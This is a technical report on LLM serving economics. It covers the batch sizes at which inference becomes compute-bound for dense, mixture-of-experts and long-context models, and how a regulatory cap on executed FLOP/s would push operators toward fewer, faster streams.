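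The experiment raised the load by adding streams and by using speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens of a stream and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. If the small model guesses eight tokens for each of 16 streams, the large model processes 128 tokens per pass and still reads its weights only once. The point where arithmetic becomes the limit is therefore a number of tokens per pass, which equals the number of streams only when each stream advances one token at a time.

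The formula can only describe the fully connected layers, which hold the shared weights. Their arithmetic intensity should be close to the number of tokens per pass. Four streams with eight tokens each should give 32 FLOP per byte, and He and colleagues report 31.7. The attention step reads each stream's own cache, so adding streams doesn't raise the arithmetic intensity there, and memory remained the limit at every batch size they tried.

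In the first series of runs, the small model guessed eight tokens at a time and the batch grew from 4 streams to 128. With 4, 8 and 16 streams, memory was the limit for the whole model. Above 32 streams, arithmetic became the limit for the fully connected layers. The switch therefore came above 128 tokens per pass, which fits the predicted 161.

A second series held the batch at 32 streams and lengthened the guesses from two tokens to eight. The fully connected layers reached the arithmetic limit only when the guesses were longer than six tokens, meaning above 192 tokens per pass. That is about a fifth higher than predicted. A small part of the gap comes from reading and writing the tokens' own data, which the simple formula leaves out. The fuller expression that He and colleagues use for the intensity is

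intensity = (n × h) / (2 × n + h)

where n is the number of tokens per pass and h the width of the weight table. For a table 12,288 numbers wide, as in the largest GPT-3 model, the correction moves the crossover from 161 to only about 166. Memory that delivers less than its rated speed could account for the rest, since a shortfall of 16% would be enough to put the crossover at 192. Chen's measurements found much larger shortfalls on the same type of chip, though with a single stream.

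He and colleagues' analysis sorts each case by comparing its intensity with the A100's rated peak and bandwidth, the same two figures used in the formula. It therefore supports the claim that intensity grows in step with tokens per pass, but is much weaker evidence that a real server would hold its speed up to 161 streams. Other evidence suggests that it would not. Chen's H100 took 25% longer per pass with four streams than with one, although the formula predicts no change until 295. He and colleagues also cite a calculation for a machine built from A100s with 1,280 GB of memory, which could hold 854 requests at once but had to be limited to 22 to meet a 30-millisecond target. If only weights and arithmetic mattered, a batch of 22 would be no slower than a single stream, so the caches probably used up the time.

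### What a cap does to the crossover

Suppose a regulator limits a chip to a fraction f of its peak and counts only the arithmetic actually done. The chip's memory is as fast as before, but its usable peak is now f × C. Putting this into the formula gives

capped crossover = f × B*

The crossover falls by exactly the same fraction as the arithmetic. For the model with 8 billion parameters on an H100, the effects are as follows:

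| Cap, as a share of peak | Crossover batch size | Fastest speed for one stream, tokens per second | Most tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 295 | 419 | 123,700 |
| 50% | 148 | 419 | 61,800 |
| 10% | 30 | 419 | 12,400 |
| 1% | 3 | 419 | 1,240 |
| 0.34% | 1 | 419 | 419 |
| 0.1% | below 1 | 124 | 124 |

Capping an H100 at a tenth of its peak FLOP per second cuts its total output by nine-tenths, but a batch of up to 30 streams still runs at full speed. A stream running alone on the chip slows only if the cap is below 1/295 of peak. A cap at a tenth of peak allows 21 full-speed streams on an H200, 43 on an MI455X and 46 on a Rubin in the 72-chip rack.

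How sharply speed drops at the crossover depends on how the cap works. On a chip that could not overlap reading and arithmetic at all,

time per pass = reading time × (1 + B / B*)

A rule that made the arithmetic units run at a tenth of their speed would then leave a batch of 30 with about 210 tokens per second each, half the full rate. Under a limit on average FLOP/s, the units could still run at full speed in short bursts. Each of the 30 streams would get about 380 tokens per second, the same as without the cap, and the chip's average would stay just under a tenth of peak. Real chips fall somewhere between full overlap and none.

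Proposals set caps in FLOP/s rather than as shares of a chip's peak, and under a fixed FLOP/s cap, newer chips reach the crossover at a smaller batch size. An H100 limited to 198 trillion FLOP/s, a tenth of its peak, can serve 30 streams at full speed, while a Rubin under the same limit can serve five. Because the Rubin's memory is 5.7 times as fast, each of its streams can run 5.7 times as fast and uses 5.7 times the arithmetic. A full-speed stream with 8-bit weights takes 38.4 trillion FLOP/s on a Rubin, so Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would allow about 2.6 million of them, or about 15 million of the slower streams on H100s. If operators filled every batch to the crossover, the streams would fit on fewer than 6,000 Rubins or about 50,000 H100s.

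## How do mixture-of-experts models and long contexts move the crossover?

The crossovers of 200 to 500 streams apply to dense models and very short texts. Leading open models are now mostly mixture-of-experts models, as Yuan and Long note, and people use them on texts of thousands of tokens. A mixture-of-experts model can need thousands of streams to use all of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Long texts also raise the crossover and, past a certain length, remove it, because every stream adds a cache that the chip must read. Memory therefore limits the server more than the simple formula predicts, and a cap on arithmetic has to be lower before it restricts anything. The exception is latent attention, which compresses the cache and shifts much of the work back to the arithmetic units.

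### Experts that few streams share

In a dense model, every token passes through one large block of weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces most of these blocks with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 256 experts in each such layer and picks 8, so the ratio of total to active experts, s, is 32. Each token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

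A single stream reads only the weights it uses. For each token, the chip fetches 37 billion weights and does 74 billion FLOP, or 2 FLOP per weight, just as it would for a dense model. But a second stream's token usually goes to different experts, and the chip has to fetch those too. Erdil assumes that tokens choose experts at random and independently. One token then misses a given expert with probability 1 − 1/s, and all b tokens in a batch miss it with probability (1 − 1/s)^b, so

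share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

R1's two parameter counts imply that about 16.5 billion weights serve every token and 654.5 billion belong to the experts. The formula then gives these averages:

| Streams in the batch | Share of experts read | Weights read, billions | FLOP per weight read | FLOP per weight, dense model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 37 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 27% | 195 | 3.8 | 20 |
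| 32 | 64% | 434 | 5.5 | 64 |
| 100 | 96% | 644 | 11.5 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 671 | 110 | 2,000 |

Unlike streams in a dense model, R1's slow each other well below the crossover. A pass with 100 streams reads 17 times as much as a pass with one, so each stream could run up to 17 times slower than it would alone, with more than 95% of the arithmetic still idle. Erdil's full model, which also counts network delays, predicts a milder slowdown. It gives DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design as R1, at most 215 tokens per second for one stream on 14 H100s. The setup that best matches what customers seem to pay for serves 247 streams on 54 H100s, at 116 tokens per second each. (Both figures assume speculative decoding.)

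Yuan and Long estimate that R1 with 4-bit weights needs about 4,700 streams to use all of an H100's arithmetic capacity. They get this by multiplying 148, the crossover for a dense model in that format, by 32. This is right for the expert layers alone, but 16.5 billion of the 37 billion active weights are used for every token, and the arithmetic on those reaches its limit at 148 streams. For the model as a whole, the time to read the weights from memory equals the arithmetic time at 148 × 671 / 37, or about 2,700 streams. Between 148 and 4,700 streams, arithmetic limits some layers and memory limits the others, so the slowdown is gradual.

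An eight-H100 server couldn't hold that many streams anyway. After 336 GB of 4-bit weights, it has about 300 GB free. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own account of the design, gives a cache size of 70 KB per token, so a stream of 32,000 tokens takes 2.3 GB and the server can hold about 130 of them. Yuan and Long's limit of about 2,200 streams of that length looks far too high. It would be right for streams of about 2,000 tokens.

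With a cap at a tenth of an H100's peak, R1's crossover is still about 270 streams, because a batch of that size reads nearly every expert. With a cap at 1% of peak, it is only about three, because a small batch shares few experts and behaves almost like separate streams. A single stream starts to slow at the same cap as in a dense model, about 0.7% of peak with 4-bit weights and 8-bit arithmetic. The higher crossover therefore helps large batches under a loose cap but does little for small ones under a tight cap.

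Random routing is a simplification. If some experts are chosen more often than others, a batch reads fewer of them and the crossover is somewhat lower. The crossover depends on how many parameters are active rather than on model size in itself. This also applies to the newer DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters that *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) follows.

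### DeepSeek-R1 in service

Yuan and Long also calculate the utilisation of real servers, meaning the arithmetic done on the weights as a share of the server's 16-bit peak. In tests, one server with eight H100s ran R1 at about 620 tokens per second in total for roughly a hundred users, or 0.6% of peak. With a single user, it produced some 32 tokens per second, or about 0.03% of peak. Under the roofline model, a single user could get far more than that if all eight chips could read their shares of the weights at once. Chen measured a similar but smaller shortfall on dense models.

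Operators raise utilisation by spreading the experts over many chips, so that each chip holds only a few and receives tokens for them from thousands of users. Yuan and Long write that DeepSeek reaches 20 to 25% utilisation by spreading the experts over 144 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and the arithmetic rates that LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists for it match the H100's.

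DeepSeek's own figures give a lower number, 14% of peak by the same measure. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that DeepSeek's servers averaged 14,800 output tokens per second for each node of eight H800s. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a translation of DeepSeek's account, gives 14,800 for each H800, but its daily totals show that the figure must be per node. At 14,800 tokens per second, the day's 168 billion output tokens would occupy 131 nodes, and the 608 billion input tokens would occupy another 96 at the reported input speed. The total of 227 nearly matches the average of 226.75 nodes that DeepSeek reported.

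The 20 to 25% range fits other operators' tests better. LMSYS, which publishes results for the serving program SGLang, tried to match DeepSeek's system on 96 H100s.

| Deployment | Output tokens per second, per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, one user | 4 | 0.03% |
| Eight H100s, about 100 users | 78 | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek's own service, H800s | 1,850 | 14% |
| vLLM on several H200 nodes | 2,200 | 16% |
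| SGLang on 96 H100s | 2,790 | 21% |

The SGLang row comes from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) and the H200 row from vLLM. LMSYS's later *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 7,583 tokens per second per chip on Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack. That is between 20% and 25% of the newer chip's peak, so utilisation hardly changed between the two generations. Part of the gap between these results and DeepSeek's 14% is probably because DeepSeek averaged a full day of real traffic, while the tests used a steady load.

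A rough check suggests that DeepSeek ran its experts close to the crossover, as a busy operator should under Erdil's simple model. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), so a node served about 700 streams and a group of 144 chips about 12,700. Zhao and colleagues explain that the system splits each batch in two, so one half computes while the other half's data crosses the network. Each half would send about 200 tokens to each expert per pass. For 8-bit weights on an H800, the crossover for a single expert is 148 tokens with 16-bit arithmetic and 295 with 8-bit.

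Spreading the experts across chips makes the network another limit on the speed of one stream. Zhao and colleagues calculate that limit for a system where each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. In every layer, the chips send each token to nine experts (eight chosen by the router and one that all tokens use) and collect the results. Over links of 400 gigabits per second, this takes 14.8 milliseconds for all 61 layers, which allows 67 tokens per second. On the 72-chip Blackwell rack, the same traffic would allow about 1,200 tokens per second, though Zhao and colleagues call this figure purely theoretical. At 32 tokens per expert, the chip does 64 FLOP for each byte of expert weights. That is about a ninth of the H800's 8-bit ridge point, so the chip's arithmetic rate could fall a long way before expert computation slowed the stream.

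A single user needs little hardware. Zhao and colleagues report that a server with one consumer graphics card, costing about $10,000, can run the full DeepSeek-V3 model at nearly 20 tokens per second. Counting only the operations that use the model's weights, that speed requires about 1.5 trillion FLOP/s.

### Caches that grow with the batch

So far the calculations have left out the time spent reading KV caches, which the simple crossover formula can include. Let W be the bytes of weights the chip reads per pass, K the bytes of cache per stream, f the FLOP one stream needs per token (f stood for the capped share of peak in the last section) and R the ridge point. With b streams, reading takes (W + b × K) / M and arithmetic takes b × f / C. The two are equal at

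b* = W / (f / R − K)

The term f / R is the number of bytes the chip could read in the time it needs for one stream's arithmetic. If the stream's cache is larger than that, each added stream adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so reading always takes longer and there is no crossover. With no cache, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

In Llama 3 70B, a dense model, reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic at just under 1,500 tokens. Patel and Singh give the cache as 42.9 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens at 16 bits, which is 164 KB per token at 8 bits. The weights need 140 billion FLOP for each new token, and an H100 with 8-bit arithmetic could read 237 MB in that time. By Erdil's formula, comparing the new token with the earlier ones adds about 2.6 million FLOP per cached token, which gives the chip time to read another 4 KB. That leaves 160 KB per cached token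 to fit into the 237 MB, and 237 MB / 160 KB gives the threshold. A cap at a tenth of peak cuts the ridge point to 59 FLOP per byte, and the crossover then exists for texts of up to about 20,000 tokens.

| Tokens of context per stream | Crossover, no cap | Crossover, cap at a tenth of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 295 | 30 |
| 500 | 445 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 902 | 31 |
| 2,000 | none | 33 |
| 5,000 | none | 39 |
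| 10,000 | none | 60 |
| 15,000 | none | 121 |
| 20,000 | none | none |

At 1,000 tokens, a cap at a tenth of peak cuts the crossover from 902 streams to 31. The drop is much more than tenfold because the uncapped server had so much arithmetic capacity that it was close to having no crossover at all. These limits matter for ordinary use, since the average output token in DeepSeek's service had 4,989 earlier tokens in its cache, more than three times the length at which Llama 3 70B's crossover disappears.

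Where no crossover exists, memory sets the pace at any batch size and some arithmetic stays idle however many users there are. With texts of 10,000 tokens, Llama 3 70B could use at most 17% of an H100's peak even with an unlimited number of streams. Memory capacity cuts this further. Eight H100s running one copy have 570 GB left after the weights, enough for about 350 such streams, which would use 15% of peak. A cap at a fifth of peak would not affect this server at all. (Each stream would get about 42 tokens per second, because an H100 can read everything in its memory in 24 milliseconds, as Erdil points out.)

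For very long texts, nearly all the data read from memory is cache, and the share of the chip's arithmetic that can be used approaches a fixed floor. The model compares tokens through parallel units called heads, and in Llama 3 70B each group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values. Erdil shows that attention can do at most 2g FLOP per value read, where g is the number of heads in a group. For Llama 3 70B with an 8-bit cache, this is 16 FLOP per byte, or 2.7% of the H100's ridge point. Without sharing, and with 16-bit values, it is 1 FLOP per byte. For OPT-30B, which doesn't share keys, He et al. report 7.0 FLOP per byte for attention when the model checks eight guessed tokens per pass, close to the 8 that Erdil's expression gives.

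Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. At 100,000 tokens of context, each stream reads 36 GB of cache for every token it writes, so seven streams writing one token each read more data from cache than the model's 244 GB of weights (at 16 bits). At $2 an hour for an H100, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, and a larger batch does not reduce that cost.

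A long context also reduces how far a cap can fall before it slows a lone stream. With 100,000 tokens in its cache, one stream of Llama 3 70B does 402 billion FLOP per token while the chips read 86 GB from memory, so it uses an average of 1/127 of peak FLOP per second. A cap would have to be below that to slow the stream, compared with 1/295 of peak for a short text. The speed of processing the long input before generation, however, does depend on arithmetic.

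Software can move these limits by reading less of the cache. In *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention*, Li and Lee (2026) have the model read only the parts of the text that seem relevant to the next token, and widen the search if that selection misses too much. Their method read 11.7% of the cache on average and made the median pass up to 6.2 times faster at 128,000 tokens, with slightly lower scores on a test of long texts. It also scans all the keys every fourth pass, which adds about an eighth of the cache to the average read. If Llama 3 70B read its cache this way, the crossover would disappear at about 6,000 tokens instead of 1,500. Li and Lee did not test long chains of reasoning, which make up most of an agent's output.

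### The exception: latent attention

DeepSeek's models shrink the cache with multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all the heads in a layer into one short list of numbers and stores only that list. Zhao and colleagues report that, at 16-bit precision, the cache takes 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, 328 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B.

The smaller cache requires four times as much attention arithmetic, because each head compares its query with a compressed list of 512 numbers, where an ordinary head would use 128. With 128 heads and 61 layers, attention takes about 16 million FLOP for each token in the cache, six times as much as in Llama 3 70B. The attention arithmetic equals the arithmetic on the weights at about 4,600 tokens and makes up two-thirds of the total at 10,000 tokens. Erdil concludes that attention arithmetic often becomes the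 limit for models with latent attention at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that this step usually takes up most of the running time when contexts are long.

DeepSeek has published *FlashMLA*, the program its chips use for this step. On an H800 it reaches 3,000 GB per second when memory is the limit and 660 trillion FLOP/s when arithmetic is, a ratio of 220 FLOP per byte. Latent attention with a 16-bit cache does about 228 FLOP per byte, so memory and arithmetic limit it almost equally, even for a single stream. Llama 3 70B's attention does 8 FLOP per byte at the same precision.

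The crossover for latent attention therefore depends on the number format. At the H100's rated 16-bit ridge point of 295, reading a 16-bit cache would take slightly longer than the arithmetic on it, and the crossover would disappear at about 15,600 tokens. At the speeds FlashMLA reaches, the crossover never disappears. With an 8-bit cache, which one version of FlashMLA supports, longer texts lower the crossover. For R1 with 8-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, it falls from about 2,700 streams on very short texts to 1,500 at 10,000 tokens and 310 at 100,000.

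The utilisation figures for R1 are also too low, because Yuan and Long count only the arithmetic on the weights. At DeepSeek's average of 4,989 cached tokens, attention adds about 80 billion FLOP to the 74 billion for the weights, which raises the company's utilisation from 14% to about 29%. For the SGLang test on 96 H100s, with inputs of 2,000 tokens, the corrected utilisation is about 30% instead of 21%.

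With latent attention, a cap can be much higher and still slow a lone stream with a long text. Suppose R1 runs one stream with 100,000 tokens in its cache, on hardware with the combined memory bandwidth of one H100 (in practice the model needs several chips to hold it). For each token, the chips read 37 GB of 8-bit weights and 7 GB of cache, which takes 13 milliseconds, and do about 1.7 trillion FLOP. The stream receives 76 tokens per second and uses 127 trillion FLOP/s, 13% of the H100's 16-bit peak. A Llama 3 70B stream with equally long text uses 16 trillion FLOP/s.

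A cap at a tenth of that peak would slow this stream to 59 tokens per second at best, and to less if the chips could not do the attention arithmetic while reading weights. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is still far above what one such stream needs, and would allow about 790,000 of them at full speed, compared with 15 million short-context streams on H100s.

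## When the cap binds, does an operator cut speed or the number of streams?

So far this report has assumed that each stream runs as fast as memory allows, so a cap changes only the number of streams. An operator could instead keep all its streams and slow each one. Suppose a regulator caps executed FLOP/s, meaning the arithmetic the operator's chips actually do, summed over all copies of the model. The cap then sets the total number of tokens the operator can produce per second, and the operator chooses how to divide them among streams. Most operators would do better running fewer streams at full speed, and some would have a reason to run the remaining streams faster than before.

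### A fixed number of tokens

The earlier relation F = 2 × P × B × v, solved for the number of streams times their speed, gives

B × v = F / (2 × P)

Both sides are the total throughput in tokens per second. Once the cap has set F and the operator has chosen a model with P active parameters, running more streams makes each one slower.

Take the 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights on one H100, with very short texts. Each token needs 140 billion FLOP, so the chip's full 1,979 trillion FLOP/s would produce about 14,100 tokens per second. That is enough for 295 streams at 48 tokens per second each. A cap that cuts the arithmetic by 90% leaves about 1,410 tokens per second, which the operator could divide in several ways:

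| Streams running at once | Tokens per second, one stream | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|
| 295 | 4.8 | 1,410 |
| 100 | 14 | 1,410 |
| 30 | 48 | 1,410 |
| 10 | 48 | 480 |

Running fewer than 30 streams reduces total output without making each stream faster, because the chip still needs 20.9 milliseconds to read the weights. Between 30 and 295 streams, total output stays the same and only each stream's share changes.

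Slowing every stream is usually worse than running fewer at a time, even for customers who don't care about speed as such. Suppose each of the 295 streams has to write a 480-token answer. If the operator runs them all together at 4.8 tokens per second, every answer takes 100 seconds. If it runs them 30 at a time at 48 tokens per second, the first group finishes after 10 seconds, the next after 20, and the last after about 100. The average wait drops from 100 seconds to 55, and nobody waits longer. The exception is a service whose users read the text as it appears. They may prefer a slow answer that starts at once to a fast one that starts late, provided the slow one keeps up with reading speed, which Erdil puts at about 10 tokens per second.

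More simply, an operator with ten H100s can switch off nine and run the tenth with a full batch. The number of streams falls by 90%, each remaining stream still gets 48 tokens per second, and the operator saves the rent on nine chips.

### Three caps in tokens per second

The same arithmetic works for a whole company. With 37 billion active parameters, DeepSeek-R1 needs 74 billion FLOP per token, so a stream at 50 tokens per second uses 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The table starts with Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and lowers it a thousandfold at each step.

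| Cap, FLOP/s | Tokens per second, total | Streams at 50 tokens per second | Streams at 500 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.35 billion | 27 million | 2.7 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.35 million | 27,000 | 2,700 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1,350 | 27 | 2 or 3 |

The lowest cap is about a tenth of one H100's 16-bit peak, and it still allows 27 streams at an ordinary speed of 50 tokens per second. A single stream would fall below that speed only if the cap were below 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 27 million times lower than Aguirre's.

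These counts leave out R1's attention, which roughly halves the number of streams at DeepSeek's average context. They also leave out reading the input, which matters more because the model has to process every input token that is not already in a cache.

The middle cap would already restrict a mid-sized service. DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion tokens in a day, or 1.9 million per second. That takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, counting only the arithmetic on the weights and excluding input processing.

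Google is the natural comparison for the highest cap. Its chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026*, his speech to the company's developer conference in May, that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, or about 1.2 billion per second. If all of them went through a model with 37 billion active parameters, they would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, just under Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰. The monthly token count had grown about sevenfold in a year, and at that rate the computation would have passed the cap within a month of the speech. Google doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so the real figure could be several times higher or lower.

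Pichai doesn't separate input from output, but most of the tokens are almost certainly input. *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, a blog post by mithils3, quotes Epoch AI's estimates that an average request has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, while an agent's request has 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At the first ratio, Google would be generating about 140 million output tokens per second, enough for 2.9 million streams at 50 tokens per second. At the agents' ratio, there would be enough for fewer than a million streams.

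The same ratios reduce the number of streams in the first row of the table. If the model has to process 7.5 input tokens for each one it writes, a cap of 10²⁰ allows about 3.2 million streams at 50 tokens per second instead of 27 million. Reusing caches across requests would raise that number, but input would still use some of the allowance that could go to more streams.

### Why a cap makes speed cheaper

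To run each copy of the model faster than one chip's memory allows, an operator has to spread it over more chips and use smaller batches, so every chip produces fewer tokens. Without a cap, the operator could have sold those lost tokens, but under a binding cap it could not have sold them anyway, because computing them would have exceeded the limit.

How much speed an operator buys depends on what customers will pay for it. Erdil assumes that the value of a token grows with the speed of its stream as v^α, where the exponent α measures how much customers care about speed. Customers then choose the service with the highest value of

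v^α / price per token

At α = 0, customers consider only price. At α = 3, doubling a stream's speed makes each of its tokens worth eight times as much to them. Erdil found that an α of about 3 made his model fit the speeds and prices of open models that the website Artificial Analysis recorded in 2024, though some of his tables use 4. He expects speed to matter more as models reason at length and work in agent loops, where nobody reads the output as it is generated.

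Under his assumption, the operator in the single-chip example does better with fewer, faster streams. The chip costs the same either way, but for any α above zero its 1,410 tokens per second are worth more at 48 tokens per second per stream than at 4.8. They are worth ten times as much at α = 1 and a thousand times as much at α = 3.

With many chips, the comparison has to include their cost. Let T be the tokens per second that one chip produces when its streams run at speed v, and c the cost of the chip per second, so that a token costs c / T. An uncapped operator wants the most value from each chip, which is v^α × T. It raises the speed until a further 1% would cost it α% of its throughput. Under a binding cap the number of tokens is fixed, and the operator wants the most profit from each one:

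profit per token = k × v^α − c / T

Suppose customers will pay a price of k × v^α per token at speed v. Under the cap, the operator raises the speed until a further 1% would reduce its throughput by α × (price / chip cost) %. When the cap binds, the operator would like to sell more tokens than the cap allows, so the price must be above the chip cost and the ratio above one. If α is 1 and a token sells for three times its chip cost, the operator would accept a 3% loss of throughput for each 1% of speed, compared with 1% without the cap.

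Each further gain in speed reduces throughput by more than the last, so an operator under a binding cap on executed FLOP/s would tend to run fewer streams, each faster than it would be without the cap. Aguirre worries about AI systems that outpace the people in charge of them, and faster streams would make that problem worse.

### Measured curves

InferenceX, a public benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures the tradeoff between speed and throughput by running the same model on the same chips at many settings. It plots the speed each user gets against the tokens per second each chip produces. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports one configuration in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

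The benchmark's glossary, SemiAnalysis' *Arithmetic intensity*, attributes the shape of these curves to batch size, with arithmetic limiting the slow end and memory bandwidth limiting the fast end. A cap on executed FLOP/s cuts off the slow end, where the chips do the most arithmetic, and leaves the fast end unchanged.

*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that output tokens from DeepSeek-R1 on B200s cost about $0.56 per million at 50 tokens per second per user and about $4 at 125. Since a chip costs the same per hour at any speed, its throughput at the higher speed is roughly a seventh of its throughput at the lower one. Throughput falls less steeply for Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, on Nvidia's B300, according to *InferenceX, explained*, a copy of the benchmark data published by the software vendor Morph. In that test, which replays recorded coding-agent sessions, each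 chip produced 6,083 tokens per second at 50 tokens per second per user, 4,051 at 100, 2,075 at 150 and 2,027 at 200.

| Configuration | Speed per stream | Throughput per chip | Streams per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues' example | 25 to 260 tokens per second | falls to 1/30 | fall to about 1/300 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on B200 | 50 to 125 tokens per second | falls to 1/7 | fall to about 1/18 |
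| Kimi K3 on B300 | 50 to 200 tokens per second | falls to 1/3 | fall to about 1/12 |

The third column also shows how deep a cap must be before an operator can run at the higher speed without adding chips. If a cap cut an R1 operator's output to a seventh, its existing chips could serve all the remaining output at 125 tokens per second instead of 50, in about one-eighteenth as many streams. The table assumes that the mix of input and output stays the same and that each token takes the same arithmetic at every speed. Fast settings often break the second assumption because they use speculative decoding, which throws away some of the guessed tokens.

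The Kimi K3 figures show that a cap can change the operator's choice even when customers value speed only modestly. If α is 0.5, a token from a stream four times as fast is worth only twice as much. Without a cap, a chip produces three times as many tokens at 50 tokens per second per stream as at 200, so it earns 1.5 times as much at 50. If a cap limits each chip to a third of its output at 50, it produces about 2,030 tokens per second at either speed and earns twice as much at 200.

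Operators could go faster still. Shan and colleagues tested TileRT, which compiles a model into one program that stays on the chip, avoiding most of the launch delays that Chen measured. On a server with eight B200s, it ran GLM-5, a model with about 42 billion active parameters, at 494 tokens per second for a single user. The best result from conventional software at the same precision was 136 tokens per second. Reading the weights at the server's full memory bandwidth would allow about 1,500, so TileRT reaches only a third of that limit.

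At that speed the stream executes about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or about 0.1% of the server's 8-bit peak. A cap of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would allow about 2,400 such streams, and a cap of 10¹⁴ would allow two. Both numbers would be somewhat lower if speculative decoding raised the arithmetic per token. TileRT serves only one stream per server, so it is a poor choice for an operator that wants throughput. Shan and colleagues report that Xiaomi and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM, already use it for their fast services.

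### The price of fast modes

AI companies began selling speed as a separate product in 2026, which provides some direct evidence of what customers pay for it. Anthropic introduced a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The blogger Willison (2026) reported that it ran 2.5 times as fast as the standard service at six times the price, with half off for the first days. For Opus 5, the price has fallen to twice the standard rate for up to 2.5 times the speed (Anthropic, *Claude Model Pricing*, 2026; Anthropic, *Fast mode*).

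OpenAI claims the same speed-up for GPT-5.6 Sol in *Fast mode for API Customers*. Vercel, which resells access to models, lists the newer GPT-6 Astra's standard price in *GPT-6 Astra* and its fast price in *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*.

| Model | Output price per million tokens, standard | Fast | Price multiple | Claimed speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | $25 | $150 | 6 | 2.5 times |
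| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | $50 | 2 | up to 2.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $100 | 2 | not listed |

Under Erdil's assumption, a customer who pays double for 2.5 times the speed has an α of at least 0.76, or nearly 2 if they paid the full launch price. Both figures are consistent with his estimate of 3, but they apply only to customers who bought the fast mode. If most customers had an α of 3, fast modes at twice the price would have replaced the standard service.

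Patel and colleagues argue that fast modes need no special hardware, since their R1 curve on ordinary B200s predicts 2.5 times the speed for about seven times the cost. R1 is a different model from Opus 5, as they point out, but Opus 5 prices can illustrate the tradeoff. If the same curve applied, the chip time that produces a million standard tokens, worth $25, would produce about 140,000 fast ones, worth $7. An operator short of chips would therefore sell standard tokens. An operator limited by a cap has a fixed number of tokens to sell, and each million earns $25 more in fast mode, while the extra chip time costs about $3.40. Anthropic sells fast mode at double the price without any cap, so its own loss of throughput is probably much smaller than sevenfold.

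### What keeps operators from going faster

The main limitation of this argument is chips. Yuan and Long's figures for R1 on servers with eight H100s, at $21 per server-hour, show how an operator could use its 1,350 tokens per second under a cap of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The last row applies the same hourly cost to the single-user speed.

| Users per server | Tokens per second, one stream | Servers needed | Streams in total | Cost per million tokens |
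|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2.2 | 220 | $9.41 |
| 16 | 17 | 5 | 80 | $21 |
| 1 | 32 | 42 | 42 | $182 |

Yuan and Long consider the first setting too slow for anyone to offer. Going from 17 tokens per second to 32 would raise the cost per token almost ninefold, above the prices of 2026's fast modes, so this operator would probably stop at 17 or a little above. The limit depends heavily on software, though. TileRT ran a model of similar active size at 494 tokens per second on eight newer chips. At Yuan and Long's $21 per hour, that would cost about $12 per million tokens, though the true cost would be higher because a B200 server costs more and processing the prompts takes separate chips.

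The spare arithmetic is also free only if the operator has no other use for it. If a regulator capped each AI system separately, an operator could run a second system on its idle chips or rent them out, and it would lose that income by running the first system in small batches. If the cap covered every operator's whole fleet, few customers would want the spare chips, and the rental price would fall.

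Limited memory partly favours fewer, faster streams. At a fixed total of tokens per second, raising the speed of each stream leaves fewer streams, and so fewer caches to hold in memory. A cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second allows 27 million streams at 50 tokens per second. If each held 32,000 tokens of context with R1's small caches, the caches would need about 62 million GB, the memory of nearly 800,000 H100s. At 500 tokens per second they would need a tenth of that. But every group of chips needs its own copy of the weights, and fast streams need many groups. TileRT's single stream, for example, occupies a server that holds a model of 744 billion parameters.

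Many customers want cheap tokens and don't mind waiting. Anthropic sells batch processing, which returns results later, at half the standard price. When it launched fast mode, it recommended the standard service for long autonomous runs and cost-sensitive work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Someone with a thousand independent documents to check gains little from checking each one faster. For such customers α is close to zero, and the operator would use as few chips as possible, with large batches at modest speeds. The cap would give the operator no reason to speed up or slow down their streams, because the operator could run fewer jobs at once instead. Companies that now sell batch, standard and fast tokens would probably still sell all three, but fewer tokens of each.

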